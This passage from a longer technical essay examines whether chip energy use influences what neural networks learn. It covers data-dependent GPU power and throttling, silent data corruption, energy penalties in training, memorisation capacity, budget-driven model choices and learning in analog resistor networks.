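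This energy use also explains part of the measured difference between tasks. The hardware can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, but it must read each request's context separately. When Chung and colleagues ran the 32-billion-weight model on 128 requests at once, it used 0.209 joules per token in conversation and 0.312 joules per token on the science questions, where its answers were about 11 times as long.

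Suppose half of the 10,000 tokens are boilerplate that never helps the model predict anything. The chip uses 0.066 joules per new token to read each half. Dropping the boilerplate would save 66 joules over the reply, so designers have a good reason to look for ways to do it. But dropping the useful half would save just as much, so they have to measure the loss of accuracy to determine which half to keep.

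By Landauer's principle, erasing the useless half requires at least about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Vellaisamy and colleagues took their measurements with Nvidia's energy counter, which reports in thousandths of a joule, a unit more than 20 million times larger than that minimum.

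## How data values change the power and speed of working chips

Nvidia's energy counter is far too coarse to detect a saving at the Landauer limit, but it easily detects the change in energy use when a chip multiplies different numbers. In one test, the same calculation took 67% more power with random numbers than with repeated ones. Two networks of the same size could therefore use different amounts of energy only because their weights differ. Of the published measurements, this one most seriously complicates the view that digital hardware separates energy from function.

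### Why some numbers take more energy

A wire in a CMOS circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and almost none when it keeps the same value from one clock cycle to the next. Leakage current also uses some energy, whatever the data. The energy of a multiplication therefore depends on how many wires have to switch from their values in the previous one. If a multiplier receives 3 × 5 twice in a row, nothing in it has to switch the second time. The size of a change in the input matters less than which bits flip. Going from 7 to 8 flips all four bits of a 4-bit number (0111 to 1000), while going from 0 to 8 flips only one.

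In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues measured how data values affect the power drawn by an A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU before the H100. They multiplied pairs of matrices (grids of numbers) with 16,384 rows and columns. When every entry of one matrix was 2 and every entry of the other was 0.5, the GPU drew 239 watts. With random numbers between 0 and 1, it drew 398 watts.

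The figures work out to about 12 picojoules per operation for the repeated values and 21 for the random ones. The 9-picojoule difference is about three billion times the Landauer limit, so it comes from the circuit design, not from a thermodynamic minimum.

The arrangement of the numbers also affects power. Bhalachandra and colleagues made matrices in which half the entries were random and half were zero. The GPU drew as much power as with fully random matrices when the two kinds were finely mixed, but less when the random entries sat together in large blocks, because long runs of zeros passed through the arithmetic units without switching them.

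Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, tested many more patterns on another version of the A100, using four number formats. Changing the values changed the power by up to 38%. Power fell when the matrices contained many zeros, contained only a small set of values, or were sorted. But adding zeros to a sorted matrix of floating-point numbers raised the power until about a third of the entries were zero.

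A larger average value also reduced the power for floating-point numbers, probably because numbers close to 1,000, for example, share most of their leading bits. Changing the spread around an average of zero made no significant difference. The main trends also appeared on an H100 and an older V100. Gregersen and colleagues hypothesize that bit flips explain all these results. Power tended to be lower when the numbers being multiplied had more bits in common, though not in every case.

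### From power to speed

Data can also change how long a calculation takes, because a GPU slows its clock when it would otherwise exceed its power limit. The blog post *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* gives a rough formula:

power ≈ clock speed × transistor flips per cycle.

If a chip with a 600-watt limit would draw 800 watts processing some data at full speed, the formula implies that it must run at three quarters of that speed. The post tests the idea by lowering a GPU's limit in stages from 330 to 100 watts. Matrices of zeros ran faster than random ones, and their advantage grew as the limit fell. The trend reversed at 100 watts, perhaps because even the zeros needed more power than the limit allowed.

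Other measurements fit this explanation. In the test by Bhalachandra and colleagues, random matrices brought the A100 almost exactly to its 400-watt limit and ran about 4% slower than matrices of repeated values. On an ordinary processor, random values raised power by 19%, but only to about two thirds of the limit, and the speed did not change. Gregersen and colleagues chose matrices small enough to avoid constant throttling, and their running times agreed to within microseconds.

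Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect on time through a mistake in their tests. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, they compared two methods of moving data between GPUs, and one seemed to make the multiplications faster. But one test used normal random weights, while the other used whatever numbers happened to be in memory. The advantage disappeared when both tests used the same kind of weights.

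They then timed multiplications on a single B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, and changed only the weights. A grouped multiplication handles several matrices at once, which suits models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The grouped and single multiplications below each take about 35 trillion arithmetic operations.

| Weights | Grouped multiplication (milliseconds) | Single large multiplication (milliseconds) |
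|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 | 24.7 |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| Random sign, fixed size | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| One repeated value | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| All zeros | 18.9 | 19.4 |

Zeros cut the grouped time by 39%. This was a single run with five timed repetitions of each case in a fixed order, and Tao and colleagues did not record power, clock speed or temperature. A separate test showed that B300s slow down at their power limit. During very large matrix multiplications, the clock fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz and arithmetic speed fell by 15%. But that test varied the matrices' shapes rather than their values, so it doesn't show that throttling caused the differences in the table.

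Repeating a single value made the grouped multiplication a third faster but hardly changed the speed of the single one, which is also hard to explain by a simple count of flips. Tao and colleagues have no evidence that the chip or its software skips multiplications by zero, though they did not keep the records needed to rule out every such effect.

Real AI work often reaches the power limit. *FinGraV* (2024) reports that a large matrix multiplication made a GPU's power-management software lower the clock speed within the first few runs, and *CompPow* (2026) also describes matrix multiplications as power-limited. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power GPUs used while serving language models. More requests, longer prompts and larger models raised power only until it reached the limit, after which extra work slowed replies. Reading a prompt took more power than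 writing the reply, during which the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Data values are therefore more likely to affect speed when a chip is training a model or reading a prompt than when it is writing a reply.

### Which way the dependence runs

The weights affect which wires switch, switching affects power, and power can affect the clock speed and therefore how long the computation takes. The weights also determine the result of the arithmetic, but power and time do not affect that result, so three times five is 15 whether the chip runs at 1,174 or 960 megahertz.

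A power reading is evidence about the output only for someone who doesn't already know the weights and inputs. Machines running the same calculation provide some evidence for this. Gregersen and colleagues found that the power drawn by an identical test could shift by up to 10 watts when they moved to another virtual machine, which they attributed to small manufacturing differences between GPUs. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the same computations on 15 healthy servers, and all of them produced identical bits. They did not measure energy, but the servers are very unlikely to have all drawn exactly the same power.

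So functions can differ in how much energy they use, as selection for efficiency would require. But the function alone doesn't determine the energy used. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten neurons have about 3.6 million possible orders, and some may cause less switching than others. Gregersen and colleagues suggest sorting a trained network's weights for this reason. Doing so would save energy without changing what the network has learned.

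All-zero weights use the least energy, but a network with only zero weights ignores its input. Working networks probably differ from each other by much less than the main figures reported, because trained weights are likely to look more like random numbers than like long runs of one value. None of these studies compared trained networks with each other, but in the B300 test, the two ordinary random distributions differed by only 2% in the grouped multiplication and 4% in the single one.

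Even a large difference in energy or time would not affect ordinary training, because the loss has no term for either. Training adjusts the weights in the same way whether a multiplication took 19 milliseconds or 31.

Developers can still make energy use influence which network they choose. If a developer trains several candidate networks for the same number of hours and keeps the best, a candidate that causes less switching may complete more steps and gain an advantage. Some researchers also add an energy penalty to the loss. Both methods create pressure to use less energy, but that pressure doesn't come from thermodynamic limits.

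### Chips that return wrong answers

A faulty chip's physical state can affect its outputs. In silent data corruption, hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error, so the program continues as if the result were right. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Meta found the problem in about one in a thousand devices. By comparison, engineers had historically reduced bit flips from soft errors, which are temporary faults, to one fault per million devices, according to Meta (2025).

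Large training runs encounter these faults regularly. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, so this is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

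These rates include only events that someone noticed, and the error rate of a defective chip can be far higher or lower. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and repeatedly reran the work that had exposed each fault. The share of runs that went wrong ranged from one in a hundred million to 100%. Ma and colleagues tested 15 servers that had failed checks for silent corruption, and 12 of them made errors in a test of individual calculations. The worst got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong, while another got fewer than one in 100 trillion wrong.

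Energy use does not seem to be the immediate cause of most of these errors. Lei and colleagues traced every incident their system detected to a lasting fault in a particular GPU. One of these GPUs made mistakes in matrix multiplication only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. When the correct answer was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, it sometimes returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Zheng and colleagues also found that errors depended on the input values, and saw nothing unusual in the clock speeds or temperatures of the defective GPUs. Knowing which GPU did the work would therefore help predict an error, but a power reading might not.

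Energy use can still contribute to errors over a longer period. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists high temperatures and heavy workloads among the conditions that make silent corruption more likely. About 40% of the faults in the study by Zheng and colleagues appeared around a year after installation. The chip vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. If so, the energy a chip used months earlier would affect its results.

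The effect of these errors on learning varies. On the defective servers that Ma and colleagues tested, errors changed the gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the weights, by at most about 5% of its size in any step. During initial training, the models' loss stayed close to that of a model on a healthy server, although their weights drifted apart. During fine-tuning, some servers caused sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the model.

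Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced errors while training two small language models. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. Some errors caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly a model attends to each earlier token, caused smaller jumps but the largest lasting differences.

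The size of the damage also depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing one bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 can multiply a number by 2, by 256 or by more than 10³⁸, depending on the bit's position. A single wrong voltage can therefore change the result enormously, even though the energy involved is tiny. These errors mostly act as noise and don't favour weights that use less energy. If they favoured anything, it would be networks that tolerate the faults of particular chips.

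### Running a chip at too low a voltage

Undervolting, or running a chip below its rated voltage, links errors to energy more directly. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 10% reduction in voltage saves 19% of that energy. But transistors also switch more slowly at lower voltages. If the voltage keeps falling while the clock speed stays the same, a gate may not finish switching before the cycle ends, and the next circuit then stores the wrong bit. This can happen at voltages far above those where thermal noise matters. A power cap is safer because it normally lowers the clock speed too, which gives the gates more time.

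tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) argues that chips now run closer to their electrical limits to save energy, which leaves slightly defective circuits less room before they fail. The claim is plausible, since noise margins shrink with the supply voltage, but the post does not support it with measured error rates. The studies from ByteDance do not report undervolting as a cause of their incidents.

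If a chip ran with too little margin, the numbers it processed could affect its errors as well as its power. A burst of switching draws more current and can briefly lower the supply voltage, so weights that caused more switching might also cause more errors. Those errors would usually raise the loss, so selection based on the loss could favour weights that cause less switching. This is probably the most direct way for energy use to influence learning on a digital chip.

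Ordinary training would miss most of this effect, however. The program calculates the gradient as if every gate worked, so the gradient omits the chance that changing a weight will cause an error. A process that ran many complete networks on the undervolted chip and kept the best would be more likely to capture the effect. Engineers can solve the problem more simply by raising the voltage until the errors stop.

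### The order of additions

Working chips can also give slightly different results from one run to the next, usually because they add numbers in a different order. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, adding each 0.4 gives 1,000.4, which rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

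On a parallel chip, the order can depend on which partial results arrive first. Zheng and colleagues found that the network connecting the GPUs can also affect the order, because the communication software may combine results differently if a network card fails or a connection slows down. Changing the number of GPUs can also make the software divide the work differently. In one comparison, using a different number of GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

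The effect on the finished model is usually small. When Xia and colleagues repeated training without adding errors, the final losses differed by less than 0.0005. The largest difference at any single step was 0.009 for one model and 0.003 for the other.

These differences come from scheduling and can occur even if two runs use exactly the same energy. Power could still affect them indirectly. If the data make one GPU slow its clock, its partial results may arrive later, which may change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. The weights would then have affected the result through the chip's power use, but only by a tiny rounding difference, with no obvious tendency to favour weights that use less energy or model the world better.

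Programmers can also remove this path by fixing the order. On healthy hardware, the same inputs then produce the same bits, however long each part takes. ByteDance trains large models this way, and Zheng and colleagues found that fixing the order changed the time per training step by no more than 0.01%.

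## Energy costs in training objectives and model design

A chip's power use hardly affects its results, so energy can shape what a network learns only if people account for it in training or when choosing a model. Some researchers have added an energy term to the training objective to see what a network would learn, and nearly all developers must stay within a budget for electricity and hardware.

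### What the training loss rewards

A language model's loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, splits the avoidable part of this loss in two. Suppose a model condenses the text so far, its context, into an internal state S, and a final component called the prediction head turns S into probabilities. Compared with the best possible predictor that has the whole context,

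excess loss = I(next token; context | S) + error of the head.

The first term is the predictive information the model lost when it condensed the context. Neither term increases if S also contains information that doesn't help.

In Chedid's example, two contexts are equally likely. The next token is A 90% of the time after the first and B 90% of the time after the second. If both contexts lead to the same internal state, the best a head can do is give each token a 50% chance, and the loss rises by 0.531 bits per prediction. The loss would rise by the same amount if a network forgot the last value of the signal that flips one time in ten. A head that gave the tokens 60% and 40% would add another 0.03 bits. Storing a thousand irrelevant coin tosses as well would not change the loss.

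It is possible to write an objective that does charge for memory. One that Chedid discusses, the information bottleneck, chooses the internal state that minimises

I(S; context) − β I(S; next token),

where β sets how much prediction is worth. With β = 1, this is close to the nonpredictive information in the 2012 theorem, although the theorem counts only memory of the signal's present value. The minimum is then zero, and an empty memory achieves it. On the signal that flips one time in ten, a perfect memory of the last value beats an empty one only if β is above 1.88. An objective that charges for memory therefore also needs a strong enough reward for prediction. Ordinary training has the reward but not the charge. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, but it depends on the size of the weights and not on whether the information in them is useful.

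### What networks remember in their weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They counted as memorised any bits saved by encoding a sequence with the trained model's probabilities. The total memorised grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

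Memorising these sequences lowers the training loss because they recur during training, but it doesn't help the model predict new random sequences. Ordinary training can therefore reward memory that has no later use.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the set-up. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 from a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2.00 bits per weight in adapters, small sets of weights that developers add to a finished model to fine-tune it. That is a lower bound, because the measure ignored sequences that the adapter had only partly learned.

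Real text is different because it contains patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full. With still more data, they memorised less of individual passages and got better at predicting new text. On the largest datasets, they completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so the successes probably came from general knowledge of the language. It is therefore uncertain how much useless memory a large commercial model has in its weights.

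The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy for erasing everything that a model with 8 billion weights could memorise at 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, about as much as an H100 uses for 120 arithmetic operations.

### What networks remember about their context

There is stronger evidence of unneeded detail in the internal state a model computes as it reads. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost never lead a standard language model to the same internal state at the last token. The state changes smoothly with the weights, so for any two prompts, the weights that make their states identical form a set with zero volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in that set, and ordinary training steps cannot compress a whole region of possible weights into it. Billions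 of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions.

Another of Chedid's examples shows why some of this detail is useless. Someone picks one of two biased coins, without revealing which, and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands on A 80% of the time and the other lands on B 80% of the time. The best prediction for the next toss depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs, so it is the same after AAB and ABA. There are over a million possible sequences of 20 tosses but only 21 possible differences. By the theorem, a language model trained on these tosses would almost certainly still be in different states after AAB and ABA.

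But the theorem assumes that the numbers in the state are exact, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding can break the guarantee. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. The difference between two states can also be too small to be useful. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the states in each layer carry, and found that it grows with the length of the context and then levels off.

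Most of the internal state also has little effect on the next prediction. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) calculated the directions in which small changes to a model's internal state would alter its output most. They then shifted the state by equal amounts in these sensitive directions and in insensitive ones. At almost every layer, shifts in the sensitive directions changed the output probabilities by orders of magnitude more, and the effective number of sensitive directions was far smaller than the number of dimensions. The state can therefore hold a lot of information that is irrelevant to the next prediction, and the loss creates almost no pressure to remove it.

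Information that doesn't help predict the next token may still help predict a later one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small transformer, the standard type of language model, trained on a repeating pattern of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help the network predict the second, but the network needs it to predict the third. A measure based only on the next token would count the first bit as nonpredictive when it appears, although one step later it provides a full bit of information about the next token.

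An ideal observer of this sequence would track the probability of being at each point in the rule. There are 36 such sets of probabilities, or beliefs, and many of them give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal states matched distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The match appeared only when they combined all the layers, not in the last layer alone, so the network seems to drop some of these distinctions once they no longer matter for its output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found information about later tokens in the states of language models. Some memory that looks useless is therefore preparation for later predictions, but the order of the coin tosses can never become useful.

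### Networks trained to save simulated energy

*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (Ali, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2012 theorem and reports that an energy penalty alone can make a network predict. In predictive coding, a theory of the brain, some neurons predict incoming signals and cancel them, so that other neurons pass on mostly the errors.

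Their network had 784 units, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit. It was recurrent, so each unit's output fed back into the network at the next step. The images came in numerical order, starting from a random digit and returning to 0 after 9. At each step, a unit added the brightness of its pixel, x, to the signal p it received from the other units. It then output the sum if this was positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusted only the connections between units, so the network could not save energy by ignoring the images. The loss was the average size of the sum, |p + x|, with no term for any other task.

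After training, the units cancelled the expected digit before it arrived, and the cancellation became more precise as the sequence went on. About 17 units carried predictions, and about 550 responded differently when a digit appeared out of order. When Ali and colleagues disabled the prediction units, the network's energy use did not keep falling over the sequence. Disabling the same number of other units made little difference. The main results also held for colour photographs of animals and vehicles shown in a fixed order of categories.

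The penalty explains most of this. The magnitude of p + x is smallest when p equals −x, so the network has to produce the negative of an image it has not yet received. Changing the sign of p turns the loss into an ordinary prediction error, |x − p|. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little to no difference" between minimising this energy and predicting the input. They argue that the division into prediction and error units is still a discovery, because the loss does not require it. That seems fair, though it concerns how the network makes predictions rather than why it makes them.

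The choice of penalty can determine whether a network needs memory to score well. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0 or 1 and flips one time in ten. With no memory, the best constant value of p leaves an average penalty of 0.5. If p is minus the last brightness, the average falls to 0.1, because that prediction is wrong one time in ten. But if the penalty covers only the unit's output, the network can avoid it entirely without remembering anything, because setting p to −1 at every step keeps the output at zero for either brightness.

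Ali and colleagues saw much the same thing in control networks trained with an output penalty. These networks suppressed their inputs broadly and made no sharp predictions. They were less active than the main networks but sent much stronger signals across their connections, so they used more energy in total. The measure of total energy weighted activity by one third and transmission between units by two thirds, following estimates for the mammalian cortex. Another control, which also penalised large connection weights, could come close to the main networks in energy use, but again by broad suppression. Low energy use by this measure therefore did not require sharp predictions, which is stronger evidence against a general link between the two than the main result is for one.

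*Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) tests a similar idea with more realistic neurons, which communicate in brief pulses called spikes. Each neuron had one voltage for signals coming up from the image and another for signals coming down from later layers. The network learned to classify handwritten digits, and an extra term in the loss penalised the difference between the two voltages. The control network was trained without this term.

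With the energy term, the network spiked less and had smaller weights, but its error rate rose from 1.83% to 2.41%. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the output to a particular digit and showed the network a blank image, a simple decoder could reconstruct that digit from the network's neural activity, but not from the control's. Fixing the output also let the network fill in the hidden half of an image.

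Here too, much of the result is built into the penalty. Zhang and colleagues say that the voltage difference can be read either as electrical energy within the neuron or as a comparison between the two signals. Training the signals from later layers to match those from the image amounts to training them to predict the image. Penalising the number of spikes would have tested energy saving more directly. Whether predictive coding saves energy at all is also still under debate, according to *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024).

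In both studies, the energy was a number that a program calculated for simulated neurons. A GPU performs about as many multiplications for a network with small signals as for one with large signals. The penalty is part of the program's logical state, so it would have had the same effect on training if the chip had used twice or half as much power.

### Choosing weights that switch less

Other researchers have used energy estimates based on real circuit designs. Some weight values cause less switching in a multiplier than others, so a network restricted to those values uses less energy. Fang, Zhang and Huang (2025) applied this to image classifiers in *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration*. They simulated a digital chip with a 64 × 64 grid of multipliers and estimated the power each weight value would draw in each layer, given the signals that layer normally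 handles.

An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. For each layer, Fang and colleagues found about 32 values that kept the network accurate. They then removed values one at a time, starting with those that saved the most energy for the least loss of accuracy, until about 16 remained. They also removed many weights, beginning with the layers that used the most energy. Across three networks, these changes saved 50 to 59% of the energy and lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points.

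For one of these networks, they also tried keeping the values that used the least energy without checking accuracy.

| Weight values allowed | Energy saved | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | none | 92.5% |
| 20 with the lowest energy | 57.5% | 89.6% |
| 16 with the lowest energy | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| 16 chosen for both energy and accuracy | 58.6% | 89.4% |

The two sets of 16 values differ by less than one percentage point in energy but by 30 points in accuracy. Selecting for energy alone would favour the less accurate network, which gets two in five images wrong. Fang and colleagues could identify the better set only because they also measured accuracy.

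Other savings, like those from reordering a layer's neurons, don't affect the network's function. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bit Transition Reduction by Data Transmission Ordering in NoC-based DNN Accelerator*, sorted numbers by how many 1s they contained before sending them across a chip. Neighbouring numbers then had more bits in common, which reduced switching on the wires by up to 32% for 32-bit numbers and 41% for 8-bit numbers. The numbers can be sorted because, as *'1'-bit Count-based Sorting Unit to Reduce Link Power in DNN Accelerators* (2026) explains, a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, apart from rounding.

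These experiments suggest that the penalty, not physics, shaped what the networks learned. Ali and colleagues' networks learned to predict, but their penalty was a prediction error and had little to do with the chip's energy use. Fang and colleagues used realistic estimates of chip energy, and their networks became slightly worse at their task. Neither study penalized nonpredictive information. Some analog hardware includes physical power in the learning process, but on a digital chip a programmer has to write the energy term into the training objective.

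### Budgets as a form of selection

A more serious objection is that energy use influences which models developers choose even when the loss function doesn't include it. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme et al., 2026) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 50 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 5 million dollars of electricity, not counting the chips. Developers have good reason to prefer designs that use less energy, and they discard many that use more. The networks that reach the public have therefore been selected partly for their energy use, much as flies' eyes have.

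The objection is correct but incomplete, because its relevance to the original argument depends on which networks this selection favours. The main methods of saving energy have quite different effects.

One method is to store each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the energy needed to move and multiply it. The memory experiments suggest that networks can often spare these bits. Morris and colleagues found that going from 32 bits per weight to 16 lowered capacity by only 8%, from 3.83 to 3.51 bits per weight. A chip that reads a 16-bit weight moves all 16 bits, although the weight can hold only about 3.5 bits of memorised data. Below about 4 bits per weight, a full network would have to lose some of what it had memorised. But rounding a weight doesn't separate useful information from useless, so developers have to test the smaller model to find out what it has lost.

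Pruning works in a similar way. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) describes removing the weights that contribute least to the output, retraining the rest, and repeating until accuracy has fallen by 1%. This saves arithmetic and memory access, but the accuracy limit determines how many weights can be removed.

Sparse expert models save energy without giving up storage because they contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. In tests by Chung and colleagues, one such model had seven times as many weights as a model that uses all its weights for every token, but took roughly one to three times as much energy per token. If each weight can hold a similar number of bits in both designs, the sparse model can store far more per unit of energy. In this case, engineers trying to save energy have chosen designs with more room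 for useless memory.

Designers can also save energy by shrinking a model's memory of its context, which takes far more energy to read than to erase. The simplest way is to blend all past tokens into a running average of fixed size. *EMA Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested averages of this kind. An average that keeps 98% of its content at each step still has 36% of a token's contribution after 50 steps, but only 2% after 200. Tokens fade with age regardless of their usefulness, so an important name fades as fast as the word "the". A larger predictor did not help, because no predictor can recover information that the average has lost.

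A better method requires information about what matters for prediction. Mudarisov and colleagues used their sensitivity measure to score each token by how much it affected the model's output, and skipped updates for tokens with low scores. This was competitive with other ways of choosing tokens. It removes memory that contributes little, as the energy argument predicts. But the scores come from the model's predictions, and the energy saved depends only on how many updates the chip skips.

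Some methods that limit power during training leave the model almost unchanged. Braga and colleagues slowed the clocks of GPUs that would otherwise have been waiting for data or for other GPUs. This saved up to 46% of the energy in tests on twelve models, and training took 4% longer on average. Running the GPUs at a fixed lower speed throughout also saves energy but slows training more. For a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, it saved 22% of the energy and made training 18% longer. Neither method changes the loss or the rule for updating the weights.

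Schultheis, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026), in *One Simple Trick for Improving the Performance of Energy-Limited Local Inference and Training*, found that splitting up a demanding computation can save both time and energy. A small desktop computer overheated and slowed down whenever it reached the last layer of a language model, which required a long burst of multiplication. They divided that step into four smaller parts, alternating multiplication with less demanding work. The same training run took 16.5 minutes instead of almost 21, and 49 watt-hours instead of 57, with no change in the total arithmetic. A developer with a fixed energy budget could therefore train for about 16% more steps. The final network would differ because it had trained for longer on the same loss.

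### Smaller models and general patterns

The best case for the objection concerns model size. Morris and colleagues found that models began to generalise when the data exceeded their capacity. One possible explanation they mention is that a model that can no longer memorise each example separately has to save space by storing what many examples have in common. If energy costs keep models small, they might therefore push networks towards general patterns, which is close to the conclusion of the energy argument.

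Rough figures suggest that a developer who chooses a smaller model to save money is also choosing one that cannot memorise all its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of that size, it would contain nearly 200 times as many bits as the model could memorise. Memorising all of it would take about 1.6 trillion weights, if the capacity of 3.6 bits per weight applies at that scale. Such a model would need much more hardware and, unless it were very sparse, much more energy per token.

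The effect doesn't always favour smaller models. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, predictions on new text got worse as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Shrinking a model could therefore make it better or worse at generalising, depending on how its original capacity compared with the amount of data. Adding data also takes a model past its capacity, but uses more energy. A small model can run out of room for useful facts as well as useless ones.

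This pressure also has little to do with the Landauer limit. Reading a bit from a GPU's main memory takes over a billion times as much energy as that limit, whether or not the bit is predictive. If two networks have the same design and the same number of weights, the one with more useless memory doesn't systematically use more energy. It is at a disadvantage only if the useless memory takes space from something that would lower the loss, which would be equally true if electricity were free and memory scarce.

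The budget objection shows that the fourth premise is too simple. Training acts on logical results, but developers choose between designs based on both their results and their running costs. Those costs depend on the number of operations, the amount of data the chip moves and the price of hardware. Budgets therefore affect how large a model is, how precisely it stores its weights and how much of its context it keeps, so energy has some influence on what digital networks learn. The original claim, that the thermodynamic bounds do not affect which function a network learns, still holds.

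## Analog and neuromorphic hardware that learns

Energy can steer training on a digital chip only if a programmer writes it into the objective. Some analog circuits compute by settling into the state that dissipates the least power, and they learn by comparing the power dissipated in two such states. If energy shapes learned functions anywhere in electronics, it is most likely to do so in these circuits.

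### How a resistor network computes

A resistor network consists of nodes joined by resistors. Each resistor has a conductance k, the current it carries per volt of difference between its ends. The user sets the voltages at some nodes as the input and reads the voltages at others as the output. Currents redistribute until as much flows into each free node as flows out. In a linear network, the voltages that satisfy this condition are also the ones that minimise

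P = ½ Σ k ΔV²,

where ΔV is the voltage difference across a resistor and the sum runs over all of them. The actual dissipated power is twice P, and the factor of ½ is a convention.

Suppose two resistors in series connect a 1-volt input to ground, and the output V is the voltage where they meet. If both have a conductance of 1 millisiemens, P is ½[(1 − V)² + V²] milliwatts. P is 0.26 milliwatts at V = 0.6 and reaches its minimum, 0.25 milliwatts, at V = 0.5, so the circuit settles at 0.5 volts. In general the output is k₁/(k₁ + k₂) volts, where k₁ is the conductance on the input side and k₂ is the conductance on the ground side.

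### Learning from a difference in power

Stern, Dillavou and colleagues (2023), in *Physical learning of power-efficient solutions*, trained such networks with a rule called coupled learning. In the free state, the trainer applies only the inputs. In the clamped state, the trainer also nudges the output a fraction η of the way towards its target. As *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) explains, the clamped state must dissipate more than the free state unless the output is already correct, because the free state is the minimum. Each conductance then changes at the rate

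−(α/η) × ∂(P_clamped − P_free)/∂k = (α/2η) × (ΔV_free² − ΔV_clamped²),

where α sets the speed. A resistor needs to know only its own two voltage differences, so no computer has to calculate a gradient for the whole network.

If the target in the two-resistor circuit is 0.8 volts and η is 0.1, the clamped output is 0.53 volts. Clamping lowers the voltage across the first resistor from 0.5 to 0.47 volts, so its conductance rises, and raises the voltage across the second from 0.5 to 0.53 volts, so its conductance falls. Both changes raise the output, and learning stops when the first conductance is four times the second.

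*Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (Guzman, Martins and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a double optimisation, in which the voltages minimise power while the conductances minimise error. *Coercivity and Local Convergence of Physical Learning in Linear Circuits* (2026) gives the first local convergence analysis of coupled learning and two related rules, for linear circuits and very small nudges.

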